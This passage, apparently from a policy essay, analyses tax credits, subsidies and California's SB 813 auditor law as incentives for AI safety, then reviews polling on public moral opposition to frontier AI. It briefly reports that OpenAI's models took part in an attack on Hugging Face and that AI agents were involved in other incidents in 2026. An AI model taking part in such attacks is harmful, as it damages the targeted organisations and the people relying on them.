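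The company that claims the exemption may not be the one training the model. If a developer rents its servers, the state would have to make the server owner's tax break depend on the developer's safety practices. Conditions on tax breaks for new equipment would still reach many developers quickly, because operators might replace their server racks every couple of years, according to CBS News. Developers could not escape a condition on the federal write-off by moving to another state.

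### A deduction or credit for safety spending

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests letting AI companies deduct an extra 50 per cent of their safety spending. A company that pays a safety researcher $1 million can already deduct the salary, which saves it $210,000 at the 21 per cent federal rate. The extra $500,000 deduction would save another $105,000 and reduce the salary's after-tax cost from $790,000 to $685,000.

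That $105,000 is a subsidy of 10.5 per cent, which would cover only 0.84 of the 8 per unit that the practices cost in the running example. An unprofitable developer would gain nothing until it made a taxable profit. If it could carry the deduction forward for five years, the benefit would be worth about $82,000 today at 5 per cent interest. The post's author concludes that the idea so far has more problems than benefits.

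The deduction would also reward companies for employing researchers they already have. The 25 per cent credit proposed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) is meant to prevent this by requiring a developer's spending to exceed the previous year's. The developer must also publish its findings, subject to security, and maintain a public policy for managing risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

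ARI's memo does not make clear whether the credit covers all safety spending or only the increase over the previous year. Suppose a developer spends $100 million one year and $110 million the next. If the credit covers only the increase, the developer receives $2.5 million. If it covers all safety spending once the total exceeds the previous year's, the developer receives $27.5 million, and would have received $25 million for increasing its spending by a single dollar.

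A credit that covered only the increase in a developer's spending over the previous year would save public money but weaken the incentive, just as resetting the baseline every year weakens the incentive from a reduction payment. A developer that spent an extra $10 million for one year would gain $2.5 million of credit and could lose the same amount the next year. A developer that permanently raised its spending by $10 million a year would receive the $2.5 million only once.

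Tax officials can confirm that a company paid someone a salary, but they may not be able to tell whether that person worked on safety. Narotzki, who reviewed a similar proposal by Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge such claims and could need retraining or outside help.

OpenAI has also asked for an update to a computer-related rule that may exclude modern AI research from the ordinary research and development credit. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request. If Congress wanted to attach a safety condition to the credit, it would have more bargaining power before widening it than afterwards.

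### Catalytic regulation

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, uses the title phrase for policies that reward safety instead of punishing its absence. Arbel argues that such rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians see AI as a race with China, because senators can support them without having to defend restrictions on American companies. This is close to Waldman's argument about subsidies, but Arbel also thinks rewards could help researchers discover which safety standards later laws should require.

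Arbel's main proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases, and regulators later approved hundreds of treatments. AI developers, like drug companies, have plenty of money, but Arbel wants to change how they spend it. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent. However, AI safety has no test as clear as the ones drug regulators use to check whether a treatment works for a particular disease.

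Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, for example 10 per cent of the price, for using AI services that pass a safety certification. If this credit made each unit of the developer's compute earn 10 per cent more, the developer's surplus with the safety practices would rise from 1,296 to about 1,528, still below the 1,600 it earns without them. The credit would have to reach about 13 per cent for the developer to gain from certification.

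A buyer credit could also influence foreign developers, because they would need certification to compete on equal terms for American customers. Arbel cites foreign manufacturers that adapted their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The precedent is less encouraging about whether a credit would last politically, since Congress ended the credits for electric cars and home efficiency improvements in the 2025 budget law.

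Developers that lead in safety could also receive faster security clearances, access to government data and priority when the federal government buys AI services. This would matter most to companies that want government customers. Arbel's cheapest proposal is a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. He points to a voluntary workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages. Some of those workplaces may have been safer than average before they joined, just as careful AI developers would be the most likely to seek a medal.

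The tax proposal in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* includes penalties as well. The paper's abstract proposes recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. In the earlier version that Narotzki reviewed, companies would also have paid surcharges for preventable risks. Recovering a subsidy after an accident acts like a tax on causing the accident, but only up to the amount of the subsidy. A developer that had received $50 million would repay at most $50 million, even if the accident did $5 billion of damage.

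### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 offers developers a possible advantage in court instead of money. As first drafted, it would have created a "rebuttable presumption of reasonable care" for certified models, according to BillTrack50. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. It directs a state agency to designate independent organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but it does not create a certificate for developers or their models. Developers do not have to hire these organisations or undergo an audit. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's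 *SB 813* (2026).

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The text does not require an audit to count in the developer's favour. An audit that found a serious weakness could help the person suing if the developer had done nothing about it.

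Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of facing a $500 million lawsuit and a 40 per cent chance of losing if it does. Its expected loss is $20 million. A good audit that reduced the chance of losing to 35 per cent would be worth $2.5 million, and a presumption of reasonable care that reduced it to 20 per cent would be worth $10 million. An audit that exposed a neglected weakness and raised the chance to 60 per cent would add $10 million to the expected loss. These hypothetical figures show why the signed law probably offers much less than the first draft, and why a careless developer may prefer not to have an audit.

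The treasury pays nothing for this benefit. If an audit leads a court to reject a claim that would otherwise have succeeded, the people harmed bear the loss. Liability also works somewhat like a Pigouvian tax, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Strong legal protection would weaken that incentive, so the vague wording of the final law has an advantage.

Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, although an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Outside testing can also be expensive, which makes independence harder. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that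 involved OpenAI's models.

SB 813 may reward audits that developers would have commissioned anyway. Where practicable, the state must accept work prepared for similar requirements. This avoids duplication but means a developer may not need to do anything new. OpenAI supported the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The software trade association BSA called it premature, partly because California had no general requirement for companies to audit their AI.

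California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to 0. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI in 2024, saying it applied strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether developers used the systems in high-risk settings. The contrast suggests voluntary measures are easier to pass, although concern about AI had also grown since the veto. The voluntary approach may not last, because nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an order asking for advice on placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

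### What each benefit checks and pays for

| Benefit | What someone verifies | Who verifies it | Would the developer have acted anyway? | Does it make frontier training cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data-centre exemption | Investment and, in some states, power and water use | State officials | About half the time in Virginia, by its auditors' estimate | Yes |
| Extra safety deduction | Spending described as safety work | Tax officials | Often, since it covers existing staff | Only if developers relabel other spending |
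| ARI's 25 per cent credit | Spending above last year's, and published findings | Treasury and tax officials | Less often, if it covers only the increase | Only if developers relabel other spending |
| Arbel's buyer credit | A model's safety certification | A certification body | Likely for models that nearly qualify | No, but it makes training more profitable |
| Arbel's procurement preference | A developer's safety record | Federal agencies | Likely for developers that already lead | No, but it may increase sales |
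| SB 813 | An audit under a recognised standard | An auditor that the developer may pay | Likely for developers that already have audits | Hardly |

### Whether these benefits subsidise the risk

Critics can argue that a safety credit would partly pay developers for making their models more capable. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. A larger model could therefore score higher and still be more dangerous.

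A safety grant can also end up funding training. A fixed grant gives the developer in the running example no reason to buy more compute, but a developer short of cash could use the grant to pay researchers it already employs, then spend the money it saved on training. This is a serious possibility because the leading AI companies still depend on investors. Subsidies tied to compute or sales can increase training even when developers spend all the money as agreed.

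Arbel replies that developers already have overwhelming reasons to improve capabilities, so a modest safety credit would not change how much they invest in them. He thinks a company would be irrational to risk its reputation by diverting the credit to capability research. Audits would be a further check. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also argue that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, so even a small shift in spending could increase safety work substantially.

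This is a good reply to the claim that a small credit would greatly speed up AI development. It is less convincing about waste, because a company can relabel existing work as safety without diverting any money. ARI's baseline limits this because the credit pays only when spending rises, but a company could still relabel more of its ordinary research each year.

Withdrawing tax breaks from unsafe developers requires no new public spending, but safe developers still get subsidised compute. In the example, a safe unit does 18 of harm, and the exemption makes it 1.2 cheaper than under the ordinary sales tax. A government that wanted to reward safety without encouraging more training could end the exemption for everyone and use some of the revenue for fixed safety grants.

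## Whether the public thinks frontier AI development is wrong

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and large majorities want developers to follow safety rules. But Waldman's argument requires a moral consensus against frontier training, and neither view amounts to one. Most polls don't measure whether people think frontier training is wrong.

Polls tend not to distinguish between four attitudes. People can worry about AI without blaming anyone. They can want strict rules for AI, as they do for aircraft, and still think that building it is a respectable job. They can dislike AI companies for their wealth or political spending without objecting to the models. Only the fourth attitude, a belief that building frontier models is morally wrong, would meet Waldman's condition.

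### Worry about AI

Worry is widespread, although the figures depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when YouGov (2026) asked in late May whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, 22 per cent agreed and half disagreed. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction and 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

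Before the summer of 2026, few voters treated the danger as urgent. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Much of the worry is about people other than the developers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears criminals with AI tools may blame the criminals rather than the companies that developed the tools.

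### Support for regulation

Most Americans put AI safety rules ahead of speed. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9 per cent were opposed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would put speed first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

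Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development, and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose slowing down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

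The word "until" matters in both questions because people who would let development resume after a safety test are judging risk. Regulators ground aircraft for the same reason without anyone calling aviation immoral. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, which would be an odd view to hold if they considered AI development shameful.

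### Dislike of AI companies

People judge the companies more harshly than the technology. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters of respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by political groups that AI companies or their executives back. One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for strong AI regulation, so the choice of questions may have affected the results.

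This dislike could help a government pass a tax, but it concerns money and power. The same respondents disliked campaign money from Wall Street executives and cryptocurrency firms. A voter who thinks AI executives have too much influence would think so whether or not their models were dangerous.

### Moral opposition to AI

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans think developers should never build superhuman AI, which comes closer to a measure of condemnation. That is a large minority, but we can't tell from this answer why they think so. Some may think it wrong to create superhuman AI at all, while others may doubt that anyone could ever control it.

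Waldman's condition is that people believe developers deserve to pay for what they do, and either group could meet it. A belief about consequences can support that view, as the medical evidence did for smoking. But the two groups' beliefs might not last equally well. If several years passed without a disaster, people who objected only to the danger might change their minds, and a tax that relied on them would lose support.

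*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, tried to isolate objections of principle with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. None of the statements mentions how well the weapons work or how many civilians they kill. Pollsters could test Waldman's condition by writing similar statements about training frontier models, then asking separately how opinions would change if the models proved safe.

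Psychologists have done something like this for everyday uses of AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies of Americans. The first examined moral language in news headlines, using 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and the amount rose most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

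The researchers then asked representative samples about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of people opposed it outright. Most opponents said they would not change their minds even if the technology proved beneficial. They also tended to say that they objected no matter how much or where it was used.

The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI could help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 per cent less. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and in many surveys about a sixth of people score more than one above the average. An attitude that still predicts behaviour after a year and a half could support a lasting tax if enough people shared it.

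But even if every opponent of the least popular use objected morally, they would make up only 44 per cent of the public. The study's questions were also about using AI, not training it. According to an earlier abstract, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses tested: art, companionship and legal work. The fourth was apparently chatbots, the closest of the four to what frontier developers sell.

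Two of the findings suggest that moral opposition to frontier development could be larger than these figures imply. People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others, so they may also object to training. People with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them, so someone who tells a pollster that AI wastes water or makes mistakes may be expressing a moral view.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about building AI, but only AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the public's average was 0.20 for the statement that developers should never build such systems and 1.43 for the statement that they should introduce safeguards now. Polls on regulation show the same pattern, with people close to neutral about a prohibition and strongly in favour of precautions.

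### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and developers disclosed other incidents with AI agents that summer. If these incidents turned people against frontier development, polls from September and October should show it.

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports both figures. Several pollsters also asked whether AI was developing too fast, including the Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and AP-NORC (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

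| Answer | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, YouGov, AP-NORC) | 63% in February 2026, 71% and 65% in May | 64%, published in October |

Opinion became more negative between April 2025 and March 2026, before the incidents, and then hardly changed. The second row is less reliable because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Pew, for example, recorded 16 per cent of respondents as not sure.

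Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a poll of 1,001 Americans from as early as 2023, in which 72 per cent wanted slower AI development and 8 per cent wanted faster development. Incidents may have little effect on an opinion that most people already hold. They could still have made people care more about the issue, which would matter for a tax, but Jain's figure of 6 per cent predates the incidents, so it can't show whether they did.

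### Parties and countries

Democrats and Republicans agree more about regulating AI than about whether to trust it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans want strict regulation. But between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, while the national average stayed at about 46 per cent.

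The gap between the parties may have widened further during 2026. In YouGov's poll in late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. CBS News, however, found that views did not closely follow party. If condemning AI developers became a Democratic cause, it could help a Democratic majority pass a tax but give the next Republican majority a reason to repeal it, as happened to the clean-energy credits.

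Opinion also differs by age. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier and 27 per cent in 2024. If they keep this view as they age and gain influence, a moral consensus that does not exist now could form.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. A YouGov survey from August 2025 found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than Western Europeans in all 17 areas it covered. Respondents also ranked AI low among likely causes of human extinction. European governments may, for other reasons, find it easier than American ones to pass a new tax, but they could not rely on greater public hostility to AI.

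### People with influence

Waldman weights citizens by their influence, so a national poll can mislead in either direction. Vox reported that when the 2023 poll came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". At the time, the public was more cautious than the people running the industry.

By September 2026 some of those people were calling for a slowdown themselves. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, co-ordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. According to the Los Angeles Times, the leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up.

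These leaders did not say that training frontier models was wrong, and their companies kept doing it. Their position is closer to that of fishing crews who want a limit on everyone's catch because none will hold back alone. Such companies might accept a charge that also applied to their rivals, as Swedish power plant operators did. A tax could then survive without a moral consensus, because the companies paying it consent to it. But Amodei asked for evaluators and co-ordination, and a company that supports those may still oppose a tax.

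President Donald Trump has more influence than any of them and has refused to slow AI down, arguing that this would give China an advantage. The Pulse of NH reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said, after meeting technology leaders at the White House, that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. He can still veto a tax that most adults would support.

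The call for a ban on superintelligence has unusually varied supporters outside the industry. Transformer lists Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Their statement calls for the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Pope Leo XIV's position is also conditional. When YouGov tested one of his statements without naming him, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they do not abandon human relationships.

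People with the strongest moral objections seem to have little influence for their numbers. One reply in a reader discussion of the research on moral opposition, on the blog Speak and Regret, says that AI companies have plenty of money and lobbyists while "the moralizers have little power". Common Dreams puts spending on the 2026 elections by political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $55 million. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that researchers, who are also influential, were more opposed than the public to a government ban on such systems, with an average of −0.91 against −0.13.

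### Taxes and subsidies in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from history whether people dislike being judged or dislike paying. It is easier in a laboratory market, where nobody is doing anything shameful. In *The acceptability of efficiency-enhancing environmental taxes, subsidies and regulation*, Todd Cherry, Steffen Kallbekken and Stephan Kroll (2012) had participants trade in a market where their purchases imposed costs on one another. The participants then voted on policies that would have corrected the problem and made the group better off. Many still voted against them, and subsidies won more support than taxes.

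This supports Waldman's advice to prefer subsidies more than his explanation of why they are popular. Buying a token in an experiment is neither a vice nor part of anyone's way of life, so people seem to resist taxes even when they have little to be judged for. Participants may still associate the word "tax" with some blame, though.

A subsidy might become less popular if voters knew who was paying for it. A pollster could test this by describing the compute tax and the reduction payment from the running example, then telling half the respondents that the payment leaves the treasury 1,200 worse off. The effect may be small, since showing Canadians how much they had received from the carbon rebate did not make them more supportive of the carbon charge.

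### When a fine weakens a norm

A charge can also change what people think is wrong. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

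One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy cheaply. A much larger fine would probably have reduced lateness. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weaken people's moral motives but sometimes strengthen them. The effect depends largely on what people think the incentive means.

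The parents in the day-care study seem to have understood the charge as a price, which is awkward for Waldman's claim that people understand a selective charge as a punishment. If the public saw a compute tax that way, developers might resent it less, and it would need less moral support to survive. But it would do little to create a belief that frontier training was wrong. In the running example, the developer pays 750 in tax for 750 of harm and could tell its critics that it had paid for the harm.

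If developers currently hold back partly out of conscience, a tax that lets them treat harm as paid for could be dangerous. A manager might overrule an engineer who delays a release because it feels reckless, arguing that the company has already paid for the risk. The tax would have to be high enough to replace any restraint it removed, and no one knows how high that is.

Alfonso, a reader commenting on Waldman's Interfluidity post, wrote that rewards usually shape behaviour better than punishments, and that people get angry at punishment they feel they don't deserve. He argued that young children are an exception, because they are trying to find out where the limits are and rewards can't show them that. The same may be true of companies that test how far regulators will let them go.

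### A tax on a few rich companies

Most people don't identify with frontier developers, which are not one of the large publics that Waldman warned against penalising. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called the developers' owners "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" when arguing for public ownership. A voter can agree with him and support a tax on these companies without having an opinion about training runs.

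However, many people use AI. Fortune (2026) cites a Brookings survey in which about 56 per cent of Americans said they used AI tools, and an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which only 26 per cent viewed AI positively. Similarly, The Pulse of NH reports that 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. In this respect, AI users resemble Waldman's commuters.

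Users would be more likely to feel accused if they could see more of the tax. Suppose a developer with 50 million subscribers passed on a tax of $1 billion a year. Each subscriber would pay $20 a year, or about $1.67 a month, and most would probably see it as an ordinary price rise. The developer could print the tax on every bill, as Chicago shops did with their warnings about the soda tax. But customers may trust a local shopkeeper more than an AI executive, so the same campaign might persuade fewer people.

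Distrust of developers therefore makes a tax on them easier to defend, at least while users barely notice it. The same distrust makes a safety subsidy harder to defend, even if the subsidy implies no judgment of companies that decline it, because the money would go to companies whose leaders three-quarters of Americans don't trust.
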